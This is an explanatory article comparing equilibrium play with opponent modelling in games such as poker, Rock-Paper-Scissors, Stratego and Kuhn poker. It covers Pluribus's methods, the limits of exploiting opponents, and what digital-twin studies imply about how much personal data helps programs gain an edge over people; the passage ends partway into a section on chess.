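# Equilibrium play and models of human opponents as sources of strategic advantage over people

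## What is the difference between playing an equilibrium and modelling an opponent?

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, such as poker, chess, auctions, pricing and computer security. A program that plays such a game against people can try to gain an advantage in two ways. It can compute a strategy that no opponent can exploit, or it can predict what its opponents will do and choose the reply that earns the most if that prediction is right.

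Pluribus, built by Brown and Sandholm (2019) at Carnegie Mellon University, beat elite professionals at six-player poker with a fixed strategy that took no account of who its opponents were. Noam Brown later helped build CICERO, a program from the technology company Meta that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Unlike Pluribus, CICERO relied on a model of how people play in its planning. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reported that CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game in an online league.

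Overlapping teams built one program that beat people while ignoring who they were, and another that had to learn how people behave. This difference matters outside games. If gaining an advantage over people takes detailed knowledge of each of them, then keeping personal data away from AI systems would do a great deal to prevent manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgement. If it doesn't, withholding that data would protect people less than it seems to.

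### Games, strategies and the equilibrium guarantee

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a rule that determines what each player receives for every combination of actions. A strategy specifies the probability that a player takes each available action in every situation they might face. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain always equals the other's loss.

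A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the other players' given strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Equilibrium play means playing a strategy computed to approximate an equilibrium, regardless of who the opponents are. Programs often arrive at such a strategy through self-play, in which they improve by playing against copies of themselves.

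In two-player zero-sum games equilibrium play carries a guarantee that rests on a theorem John von Neumann published in 1928. The reasoning is short. Write u(X, Y) for the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy X and the second uses strategy Y; the second player then wins −u(X, Y). Suppose that E and F form an equilibrium. By definition the second player cannot gain by abandoning F, so for every other strategy Y,

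u(E, Y) ≥ u(E, F).

By sticking to E, the first player therefore secures at least u(E, F) on average against any opponent. Game theorists call this number the value of the game. If the rules treat both seats alike, the value must be zero, because swapping seats turns a value of v into −v but leaves the game unchanged. If the rules favour one seat, the players can alternate seats so that the advantage cancels out. Either way, an equilibrium player cannot lose on average.

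*Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a program that plays several different games, describes equilibrium play as "perfect defence" and adds that the equilibrium player can win if the opponent makes mistakes. It also notes that in two-player zero-sum games the players need not agree on which equilibrium to play, since any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. The guarantee holds only on average, so an equilibrium player can still lose through a bad run of cards.

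The argument depends on one player's losses going to the other, so it fails with more than two players. In a three-player game, one player's mistake may benefit the second at the expense of the third, even if the third plays an equilibrium strategy. Players also can't rely on each calculating an equilibrium independently. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing around the ring is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each calculate one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced.

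Shared interests cause the same problem with only two players. In the game called Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a football match. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the match. If each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer, they spend the evening apart. Requiring payoffs to sum to zero does not remove the problem when there are three players. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game with all the original difficulties, by adding a dummy player who takes no actions and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs.

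The couple lack a convention, one of several workable ways to coordinate, which works only if the others use it too. For games that involve cooperation, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues warn that self-play without human data may settle on behaviour that clashes with human expectations, however much computing power it has. The two-player guarantee does not cover six-player poker or seven-player Diplomacy, so it cannot by itself explain what Pluribus did.

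### Rock-Paper-Scissors in numbers

Rock-Paper-Scissors shows the difference between the two approaches. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with probability one third. Whatever the opponent does, a player using this strategy will on average win a third of the rounds, lose a third and tie a third, for an average score of 0.

Suppose an opponent plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing Paper beats Rock in half the rounds, ties in a quarter and loses to Scissors in a quarter, so it earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average. Equilibrium play against the same opponent still averages 0.

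| Strategy | Average per round against the Rock-heavy opponent | Average per round if the opponent switches to Scissors | Most that any opponent could win per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (one third each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Always Rock | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Always Scissors | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Always playing Paper here is exploitation, which means departing from equilibrium to profit from an opponent's particular mistakes. The last column gives each strategy's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent could win against it. The Rock-heavy strategy has an exploitability of 0.25, while always playing Paper to profit from it has an exploitability of 1. Once the opponent notices and switches to Scissors, Paper loses every round, and 25 such losses cancel the average profit from 100 rounds against the Rock-heavy strategy. Deviating from equilibrium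 less often reduces both the profit and the exploitability. A player who follows the equilibrium in four rounds out of five, chosen at random, and plays Paper in the fifth earns 0.05 per round on average, with an exploitability of 0.2.

The Rock-Paper-Scissors example favours opponent modelling in one respect. Every move in the game is part of the equilibrium, so no move loses to it on average, and the equilibrium player can only break even. In most games, some moves do lose on average to equilibrium play. Suppose we add a fourth move, Feather, which loses to the other three. The equilibrium strategy is still to play Rock, Paper and Scissors one third of the time each. If each win is worth 1, an opponent who plays Feather one round in ten now loses an average of 0.1 per round to the equilibrium player, who pays no attention to the opponent's behaviour. Poker offers many chances to make this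 kind of mistake, so a program can beat people at it without studying them.

Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured how much strategies win and how much they risk losing against 43 programs from old Rock-Paper-Scissors competitions, some of them deliberately weak. Over matches of 1,000 rounds, random play averaged 0 and always playing Paper lost 613.5. The best entry, Greenberg, predicts the next move from the history of the match. It won 288 on average, and no program beat it by more than about 4. Good prediction can therefore win a lot at little risk, at least against programs, many of which have rigid habits, though people may be harder to predict.

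### What "modelling the opponent" can mean

The Rock-heavy opponent's probabilities were known. A real program has to predict how its opponent will act, and researchers use "opponent modelling" for very different kinds of prediction. A population model predicts how people in general act in a situation. Other models sort people into player types, such as strong planners or followers of habit, and predict what each type will do. An individual model predicts how one person acts, using data about that person.

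If a third of a crowd always plays Rock, a third always Paper and a third always Scissors, a population model of the crowd is perfectly accurate but gives no advantage. A program that knows the three types can identify its opponent's type after one round and win every round after that. A program with an individual model of its opponent, built from earlier meetings, wins from the first round. In a different crowd, where everybody plays Rock half the time, the population model earns the full 0.25 and individual models add nothing. The value of each kind of model depends on how much people differ from one another, and in what way.

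Experiments on Rock-Paper-Scissors have found patterns in how people play. In *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), 31 pairs of people played 480 games each. Rock was the most frequent move for 51.61% of the players, Paper for 33.87% and Scissors for 14.52%. This does not mean that people play Rock half the time, since a player's favourite move may be only slightly ahead of the others. In *Rock-Paper-Scissors Play* (Zhang, Moisan and Gonzalez, 2021), the outcome of the last round influenced the next move of 36 of the 90 players. The two main patterns among these 36 were a tendency to repeat a winning move and drop a losing one, and the reverse tendency.

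Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, analysed 298 people who each played 300 rounds against a simple learning program. Averaged over all players, the chance of each move after a given event was near one third, so a model of the population would have gained little. Individual players, however, switched between their own habits. The program updated its predictions after every round from that player's recent moves, and it finished 15.4 wins ahead on average. That is about 0.05 per round, far below Greenberg's 0.29 against other programs, although Greenberg is a more elaborate predictor.

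In *Opponent Modeling in Poker*, Billings, Papp and colleagues (1998) distinguished "generic" modelling, which treats all opponents alike, from "specific" modelling, which keeps separate statistics on each one. After a raise, a generic model shifts its estimate towards strong hidden cards by the same amount for everybody, whereas a specific model allows for how often this opponent raises. In simulations among versions of their program Loki, both kinds beat versions that did no such modelling during the hand, and the specific kind did best. Billings and colleagues cautioned that the result might not carry over to human opponents. They also held that a world-class poker program would need strong opponent modelling. A player who adjusts to opponents' weaknesses can win more than one who does not, but adjusting is not necessary to beat the best players, as Pluribus later did so without it.

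A prediction about a named person can be accurate simply because people resemble each other, so evidence for a model of people in general is often mistaken for evidence for a model of that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows this by comparing "digital twins", language models each supplied with one person's answers to over 500 questions, with the same people's answers in 19 new studies. The paper's accuracy score is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale's range, so a guess of 6 where the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

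| What the prediction drew on | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model, no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Language model with the person's full answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins' accuracy of 0.748 is weak evidence that they capture the individual. The language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, which makes it in effect a population model, and 0.746 with demographic facts, which work much like player types. The difference between 0.746 and 0.748 was not statistically significant. The correlations do show a modest gain from individual data. An earlier study of interview-based twins reported a much higher correlation, but Peng and colleagues point out that it compared answers across questions for each person. A population model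 can do well on that measure by predicting which questions most people answer with a high number.

Averages can also hide failure on the people who differ most from the rest. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave language models the social-media posts of individual users and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each user would. The models did not consistently do better with the posts than without them. Errors were smaller for people near the middle of each personality scale, where a guess close to the average is nearly right anyway. For people at the extremes, the models often still gave answers near the centre. The models tested, including GPT-4, were well behind the best of late 2026, so newer ones may do better, but a low average error would not be enough to show it.

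## How did Pluribus beat professionals without studying them?

No theorem guarantees that equilibrium play will at least break even in six-player poker, so Brown and Sandholm aimed instead for a program that consistently beat people, including elite professionals. They took the methods that had won at two-player poker and added a way of looking ahead during a hand that needed less computation. Pluribus began by playing at random and learned only by playing against itself, without records of games by people or earlier programs.

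The game was no-limit Texas hold'em, the most widely played form of poker. Each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear face up in stages. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the highest bet so far) or raise. The pot goes to the last player left or, if several remain, to the best hand. At the start of each hand in the matches, every player had $10,000 in chips, and two players made forced bets, a small blind of $50 and a big blind of $100.

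### Simplifying bets and hands

The full game is too large to solve. In the last betting round alone, private and shared cards can form about 2.4 billion strategically different combinations, and a player may bet almost any whole number of dollars. Pluribus therefore works on a smaller version of the game, called an abstraction.

Pluribus considers between one and 14 raise sizes at each decision, each a fraction of the pot, because betting $201 hardly differs from betting $200. It keeps all 169 distinct starting hands separate in the first round. In each later round, it sorts the possible situations into 200 groups and treats those in a group alike, so a nine-high straight may share a group with a ten-high straight. This grouping can blur differences that matter against experts. During a match, Pluribus groups situations only when reasoning about later rounds, never for the round it is playing.

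### The blueprint

Before meeting any opponent, Pluribus computed a strategy for the whole simplified game, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint. The algorithm was a form of Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation. "Monte Carlo" means that it samples hands at random instead of working through every possible deal. "Counterfactual regret" is a running total of how much better or worse the program would have done by always choosing a given action. Each iteration has four steps:

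1. The program picks one of the six seats to update and plays out a simulated hand, with its current strategy in every seat.
2. It goes back over each decision in the chosen seat and works out what every available action would have earned. It can do so because it holds the strategies of all six players and can simulate their replies.
3. For each action, it takes what that action would have earned, subtracts what the current strategy earns on average, and adds the difference to the action's running total.
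4. It sets new probabilities in proportion to the totals, giving zero to any action whose total is negative. If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability.

The other players then take their turns. Suppose a player with a middling hand faces a bet. Folding earns 0 from that point on, and the other payoffs in this example are invented.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
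| Iteration 1: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Payoff (average 30) | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Running total afterwards | −30 | 0 | 30 |
| Iteration 2: probability | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Payoff (average −90) | 0 | 30 | −90 |
| Running total afterwards | 60 | 120 | 30 |
| Iteration 3: probability | 2/7 | 4/7 | 1/7 |

Raising did best against random play, so in the second iteration the program always raises. By then the copies of the program in the other seats have also adjusted and call with their strong hands. This makes raising less profitable, so the third iteration mixes all three actions. The copies profit from any weakness in the current strategy, and this pushes the strategy to change, as losing to a human opponent would.

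The running totals include the early iterations, which are nearly useless because every player is acting at random. Pluribus therefore gave more weight to later iterations during the early part of the run. If iteration T has weight T, the first iteration makes up 1/5,050 of the total after 100 iterations, compared with 1/100 under equal weights. Later in the run, Pluribus also skipped actions with very bad totals in 95% of iterations.

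The computation took eight days on one 64-core server, used 12,400 core hours and cost about $144 in rented computing. Libratus, Brown and Sandholm's program that beat professionals at two-player poker in 2017, used about 1,200 times as many core hours, around 15 million according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019).

In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the strategies from all iterations converges to an equilibrium. With six players, there is no such guarantee, but two weaker results still hold. In the long run, the program does as well on average in self-play as the best single fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. The algorithm also eliminates actions that do worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, such as Feather in the extended game of Rock-Paper-Scissors. Neither result covers play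 against strangers, who may behave unlike any version of the program.

Self-play led Pluribus to some of the same conclusions as professionals. Early in training it experimented with "limping", which means entering a hand by calling the big blind, and gradually gave it up. Professionals also regard limping as a mistake for everyone except the small blind. However, Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than professionals, who frown on them. A player makes a donk bet by ending one round with a call and opening the next with a bet.

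### Looking ahead with four continuations

Pluribus relies on the blueprint alone only in the first betting round. From the second round on, it searches for a more detailed strategy for the hand in progress, and each search takes between one and 33 seconds. If an opponent bets $150 when the model contains only bets of $100 and $200, Pluribus adds the $150 bet to the model and searches again from the start of the round.

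Chess programs search by looking some moves ahead and assigning a value to each position they reach. This method fails when players hide information. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which one player chooses secretly and the other then replies. If the first player looks one move ahead and assumes the second will reply at random, as in equilibrium, Rock, Paper and Scissors all have a value of 0. The search may then settle on always playing Rock, and the second player can switch to Paper and win every time.

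Pluribus deals with this by letting every remaining player, itself included, choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand at the point where the search stops looking ahead. One is the blueprint, and the other three are the blueprint biased towards folding, calling or raising. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, made each biased version by multiplying the probability of the favoured action by five and rescaling. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, the version biased towards folding folds about 56% of the time, calls 28% and raises 17%. A plan that works only as long as the others stick to the blueprint loses value in the search, because the simulated opponents can switch to a strategy that exploits it.

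These continuations guard against changes of strategy in general and don't model any actual person. They are variations on Pluribus's own play, and Pluribus uses the same four against a cautious professional, a reckless one or another copy of itself.

The search also needs an estimate of the cards that opponents hold, which Pluribus makes by assuming that they follow the strategy it has computed itself. It begins with equal probabilities for all 1,326 possible pairs of private cards and updates them by Bayes' rule after each round. Suppose that a fifth of the possible hands are strong, and that Pluribus would raise with 80% of strong hands and 10% of weak ones. When an opponent raises, Pluribus puts the chance of a strong hand at 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. If this opponent in fact raises with half of all weak hands, the true chance is about 29%, but Pluribus does not adjust its estimate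 to the opponent's actual play.

Brown and Sandholm call this "unsafe" search because it can produce highly exploitable strategies even in two-player games. They used it because careful versions tend to beat the safe alternatives in practice. To limit the risk, Pluribus always searches from the start of the current betting round, which allows for opponents who have already changed strategy within that round. Its interpretation of a raise is what Billings and colleagues called generic, meaning the same for every opponent, and uses no data about people.

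### Balancing play across all possible hands

If a player bets only with the best hand, the bet reveals the hand and everyone else folds. To avoid this, Pluribus first calculates what it would do with every hand it could have at that point. It adjusts those actions together so that its bets reveal little, then acts on the cards it actually holds.

Balance makes it less important to know the opponent. In a simple case, the pot holds $100, and a player who has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one bets another $100. An opponent who calls wins $200 against a bluff and loses $100 otherwise. If a third of the bets are bluffs, calling earns 200 × 1/3 − 100 × 2/3 = 0 on average, the same as folding. The bettor does equally well against someone who always calls and someone who always folds, so the bettor doesn't need to predict which kind of opponent this is. A bettor who did know could earn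 more by never bluffing an opponent who always calls and always bluffing one who always folds.

Darren Elias, a professional who played against Pluribus, considered this kind of randomised play its major strength. He said people try to do it too, but most cannot do it consistently.

### The matches against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. In the first, 13 professionals, each with over $1 million in poker winnings, took turns playing five at a time against one copy, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. In the second, one professional played against five copies. Elias and Chris Ferguson, a former World Series of Poker Main Event winner, each played 5,000 hands this way. Facebook AI (2019) later added 5,000 hands by Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of the game.

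| Match | Hands | Pluribus's average win (mbb/game) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one copy | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| One professional, five copies (Elias and Ferguson combined) | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |
| Loeliger alone | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | not reported |

The unit is the milli big blind per game, which means a thousandth of the big blind per hand. With a $100 big blind, 48 milli big blinds per game is $4.80 per hand. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if Pluribus were only breaking even.

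Luck still has a large effect on results over 10,000 hands, so the researchers scored Pluribus with AIVAT, a method that subtracts an estimate of how much luck contributed to each result. If Pluribus receives a very strong hand, for example, AIVAT deducts roughly what such a hand is worth. This cuts the variance by a factor of about nine without biasing the average. Pluribus's margin of 48 against five professionals had a standard error of 25, which gives a 95% interval from about −1 to 97. So Pluribus probably had an edge, but its size is very uncertain. Loeliger's loss of 5, with a standard error of 10, is compatible with an even contest.

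The professionals had ample opportunity to study Pluribus. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the others could track their habits, and the researchers did not disguise which player was Pluribus. The professionals could take as long as they liked over a decision but could not use software. Those who played in groups of five shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus did not adapt to any of its opponents. Brown and Sandholm note that existing methods for exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with people outside small games.

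Only the humans in these matches could learn about their opponents, and they still lost. Individual professionals in the five-player format played between 488 and 9,121 hands, so a weakness that takes tens of thousands of hands to find would not have shown up.

### Why six players did not defeat the method

There were other theoretical reasons to expect trouble besides the missing guarantee. Nobody knows an efficient way to compute an equilibrium for games of this kind, and in some small games with more than two players, common self-play methods never settle on a sensible strategy. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who was not involved in the project, said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* that it had not been clear the two-player techniques would reach the highest professional level. Sandholm had not expected to see a program play at that level in his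 lifetime.

In its 2019 announcement, Facebook AI attributed Pluribus's success to the limited opportunity poker gives players to communicate and collude. The rules forbid collusion, and players don't need allies or negotiation to win a hand. A program that has learned only by playing copies of itself therefore loses little by not sharing human conventions. Self-play without human data did much worse in Diplomacy, where players depend on one another's support.

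The structure of the game probably helps as well. Good players fold most hands at their first opportunity, so a hand that begins with six people often comes down to two. Because the chips already in the pot are then fixed, the rest of the hand resembles a two-player zero-sum game, where searching for an equilibrium makes sense. Brown and Sandholm point out that solving the rest of the hand at that stage gives an optimal strategy if the estimate of the hidden cards is right. Pluribus bases that estimate on its own strategy, so the condition holds only roughly against people.

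### Later programs that ignore who they are playing

People can learn to beat some strategies produced by self-play. Brown and Sandholm note that programs had beaten top players at the video games StarCraft 2 and Dota 2, but that people learned to beat them as they gained experience. They suggest this may be because the training methods did not guarantee convergence to an equilibrium, even though both games are in effect two-player zero-sum. If a fixed strategy has a weakness, an opponent can keep trying different approaches until they find it.

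More recent programs have fared better. Stratego is a two-player board wargame in which each side has 40 pieces whose ranks stay hidden until they clash. DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash, which sought an approximate equilibrium through self-play, had reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the biggest online Stratego platform. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, went further with Ataraxos, a program they trained for a few thousand dollars. It won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, losing one and drawing four.

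Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt. The online archive of the match quotes another multiple world champion, Vincent de Boer, who considered this a large handicap for the program because Niemeijer could look for a weakness in one game and use it in the next. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against participants who challenged it at the 2025 world championship. Ataraxos uses a second neural network to estimate the opponent's hidden pieces from how those pieces move, much as Pluribus guesses its opponents' cards.

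People have had more opportunity to look for flaws in a program for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player sees only the area around their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained it for seven days on four graphics processors, using no human games and a reward based only on winning or losing. They then left one unchanging version on the public one-on-one ladder for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Against the player the community regards as the best ever, it won 189 games and lost 67. That player had over 250 games to find a flaw in the same strategy, compared with Niemeijer's 20.

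The Generals.io program does respond to its opponent during a game. Its input includes the opponent's total army and land over the last 512 turns, from which it can infer whether the opponent is expanding or preparing an attack. But it carries nothing over to the next game, even against the same player.

*General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports a similar result for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. It reports that the program Obscuro is significantly stronger than the world's best human players. Stratego, one-on-one Generals.io and Fog of War chess are all two-player zero-sum games, where the equilibrium guarantee makes equilibrium a sound target for self-play. These victories are therefore weaker evidence than Pluribus's about games with more than two players.

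Straka and colleagues also provide a rare comparison with a program that did learn from people. An earlier Generals.io program, zero v3, began by imitating recorded games of expert players, continued with self-play and reached the top 25 on the ladder. The newer program won 22 of 23 games against it and lost the other to a connection failure. The two programs also differ in design, and the newer one trained with much simpler rewards, so the score doesn't isolate the effect of the human data, but it does show that a program could end up far ahead without that data.

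## What does equilibrium play leave unwon, and is it safe to go after it?

Pluribus's fixed strategy profited from opponents' mistakes without identifying them. But some mistakes lose nothing against such a strategy, and only a player who notices them and adapts can profit from them. Poker with three cards is simple enough to show both kinds of mistake.

### Two mistakes in a three-card game

The mathematician Harold Kuhn described the game in 1950. Anna and Ben each put one chip into the pot and receive one card from a deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King. Anna acts first and can bet one more chip or check, which means passing the turn without betting. If she checks, Ben can check or bet one chip. A player who faces a bet folds or calls. If neither folds, the player with the higher card wins the pot.

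*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) sets out in full the many equilibria of Kuhn poker. In one of them, Anna always checks. Ben then bets every King and a third of his Jacks, and he checks with a Queen. If he bets, Anna folds a Jack, calls with a Queen one time in three and always calls with a King. Ben's bet with a Jack is a bluff, since it wins only if Anna folds.

The table gives Ben's average result in chips for each of the six equally likely deals.

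| Anna's card | Ben's card | Both play the equilibrium | Anna calls bets with the Jack | Anna always folds the Queen to a bet | Anna always folds the Queen, Ben bluffs with every Jack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Jack | King | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | Jack | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1/3 | +1 |
| Queen | King | +4/3 | +4/3 | +1 | +1 |
| King | Jack | −4/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 | −2 |
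| King | Queen | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Average per hand** | | **1/18** | **2/9** | **1/18** | **1/6** |

At equilibrium, Ben wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because he acts second. If Anna starts calling bets with the Jack, she always loses those calls because it is the lowest card. Ben's average then rises to 2/9 of a chip, four times as much, even though he plays the same way.

If Anna instead always folds the Queen, Ben still earns exactly 1/18. His bluffs succeed more often, but his Kings win less, and the two effects cancel because of how often he bluffs. When Anna holds the Queen, three quarters of his bets come from a King and one quarter from a Jack. If she calls, she loses two chips three times in four and wins two chips one time in four, for an average loss of one chip. She also loses one chip if she folds, so how often she calls makes no difference.

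The balance that made Pluribus's bets hard to counter also keeps Ben's equilibrium play from profiting from Anna's folding. He profits only if he notices it and bluffs with every Jack, which earns him 1/6 per hand, three times the equilibrium amount.

Murgoci and colleagues calculated the same gap for several artificial Kuhn players, averaged over both seats. The "nit" folds everything except the King and never bluffs, while the "maniac" always bluffs with the Jack and always calls with the Queen. Equilibrium play earns exactly 0 from both, while the best response to each earns 0.25 per hand. The best responses are opposites, since a player should bluff the nit often and the maniac never. Equilibrium play does profit from a player who folds to every bet, but it earns only 0.14 per hand, compared with 1.00 for the best response.

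### The price of exploitation

If Ben bluffs with every Jack and Anna notices, she can call with every Queen. Ben then loses 1/6 per hand. More generally, if he bluffs with a fraction b of his Jacks, where b is at least one third, he earns

b/6 per hand if Anna always folds the Queen, and (1 − 2b)/6 if she always calls with it.

At b = 1/3 both expressions equal 1/18. Increasing b raises the first and lowers the second twice as fast. By setting b = 1, Ben gains 1/9 per hand over equilibrium if he is right about Anna and gives up 2/9 if he is wrong.

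*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes a compromise called the restricted Nash response. The player starts with a model of the opponent and a number p between 0 and 1 that expresses confidence in it. The method then solves a modified game in which the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to choose the most damaging reply. With p = 0 the solution is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

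In Ben's case the gain is half the possible loss, so he should keep bluffing with a third of his Jacks if p is below 2/3 and bluff with all of them if it is above. Larger games contain many such decisions, each with its own threshold, so the strategy shifts more gradually as p rises. Johanson and colleagues proved that for any given p, the resulting strategy earns at least as much against the model as any other strategy with the same worst-case loss. In tests on two-player Texas hold'em, they found that giving up a little of the profit made the strategy much less exploitable. This trade-off is better than the one from randomly mixing equilibrium play with a best response, as in the earlier Rock-Paper-Scissors example. But a wrong model can still do some damage, and someone has to choose p.

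Ganzfried and Sandholm set a stricter standard in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). Their player must earn at least the value of the game on average over the whole match, whatever the opponent does. It can still exploit an opponent who has already made "gifts", which are mistakes that an equilibrium player profits from automatically. The player may risk up to the amount it has gained from gifts so far.

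Suppose Anna calls with the Jack for a while. Ben then earns an average of 1/6 per hand more than the game's value of 1/18. If he always bluffs with the Jack, he can lose an average of at most 2/9 per hand relative to that value. Four hands of Anna's gifts therefore cover the most he can expect to lose in three hands of constant bluffing. Ben has to count his expected gains, not his actual chips, because chips won through lucky cards are not gifts and Anna could win them back.

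The standard also limits what a player can win. If Anna's only mistake is folding the Queen, she gives Ben nothing to risk, so he must forgo the extra 1/9 per hand. There are no gifts in Rock-Paper-Scissors, so a player who insists on this guarantee can never punish somebody who always plays Rock. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that a player can exploit opponents without exposure "in certain restricted ways", but the restrictions exclude the mistakes that equilibrium play fails to punish.

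### How many hands it takes to learn an opponent

Ben also has to discover how Anna plays, and he doesn't see her card when she folds. The clearest sign that she plays the Queen correctly is a hand in which she calls with it and shows it, which happens in two hands out of 27 at equilibrium. If she calls correctly, the chance that Ben sees no such hand falls below 5% only after 39 hands.

It takes that much work to detect a single extreme mistake in a game with only 12 decision points. Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has 936. In Texas hold'em the number is vastly larger, most mistakes are subtler, and an opponent may correct a mistake before anyone has confirmed it. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm cited this need for data as a reason not to exploit opponents.

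Some recent programs try to reduce the data they need by practising against many kinds of weak player in advance. During a match they then have to recognise a familiar pattern, which takes fewer hands than learning a strategy from nothing. Murgoci and colleagues trained their program, AlphaExploitem, against strong copies of itself, older copies and a set of handwritten weak strategies. At each decision, a neural network processes the full record of earlier hands against the current opponent. The researchers tested the program with this record visible and with it hidden. The last column below averages the best-response winnings they calculated for each opponent.

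| Game and opponents | Equilibrium play | Program, history hidden | Program, history visible | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, 7 opponents met in training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, 7 new opponents | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, 8 opponents met in training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, 12 new opponents | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

In Leduc, access to the opponent's past hands roughly doubled the program's average winnings per hand, and the gain was just as large against new opponents. The network had apparently learned to recognise general styles of play instead of memorising the strategies it trained on. Against an equilibrium opponent, the program fell just short of breaking even.

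*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) set a harder test. It created Leduc opponents by biasing the equilibrium strategy towards raising, calling or folding, but only at decisions where the equilibrium itself mixes several actions. Like Anna's folded Queens, these mistakes lose nothing against equilibrium play. Equilibrium play therefore earned close to zero against all 12 test opponents (−0.05 to +0.04 big blinds per hand), although a best response could have won 0.15 to 1.26.

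Their program first learned to predict opponents' actions while playing the equilibrium. It then trained towards the best response, more strongly against weaker opponents. Over 9,000 hands against each test opponent, it earned an average of 0.106 more big blinds per hand than equilibrium play. Most of this came from one wildly aggressive opponent, against whom it gained 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain is about 0.04, slightly less than the 0.05 it gave up against the equilibrium strategy. Its worst result was 0.171 below equilibrium play, against an opponent who called a little too often. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against somebody who rarely folds, which is the error Ben makes if he misjudges Anna.

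Neither program played against people. Almost all the test opponents followed fixed strategies, whereas a person who keeps losing to bluffs will probably start calling. The weak strategies were also cruder than a professional's play. Both results come from two-player games small enough for a computer to calculate exact best responses, which both teams used to measure how much could be won. Caen and colleagues also used these responses as training targets, and their method would need approximations in Texas hold'em.

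Yi and Yi (2025), in *Beyond Game Theory Optimal*, aimed at full Texas hold'em with up to six players, but they judged their programs by how closely the programs' choices in randomly generated situations matched a reference strategy they had built themselves. This measures agreement with the reference, not winnings against an opponent.

There is therefore little evidence from play against people. The Rock-Paper-Scissors program that Arai and colleagues tested did win by adapting to each player, but that game has only three moves, and both players' moves are known after each round.

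### Chess from a lost position

A program with little data on its opponent can use a model of people in general, learned beforehand from other people's games. Such a model is especially useful when equilibrium play offers no guidance, as in chess when a computer gives its opponent a head start.

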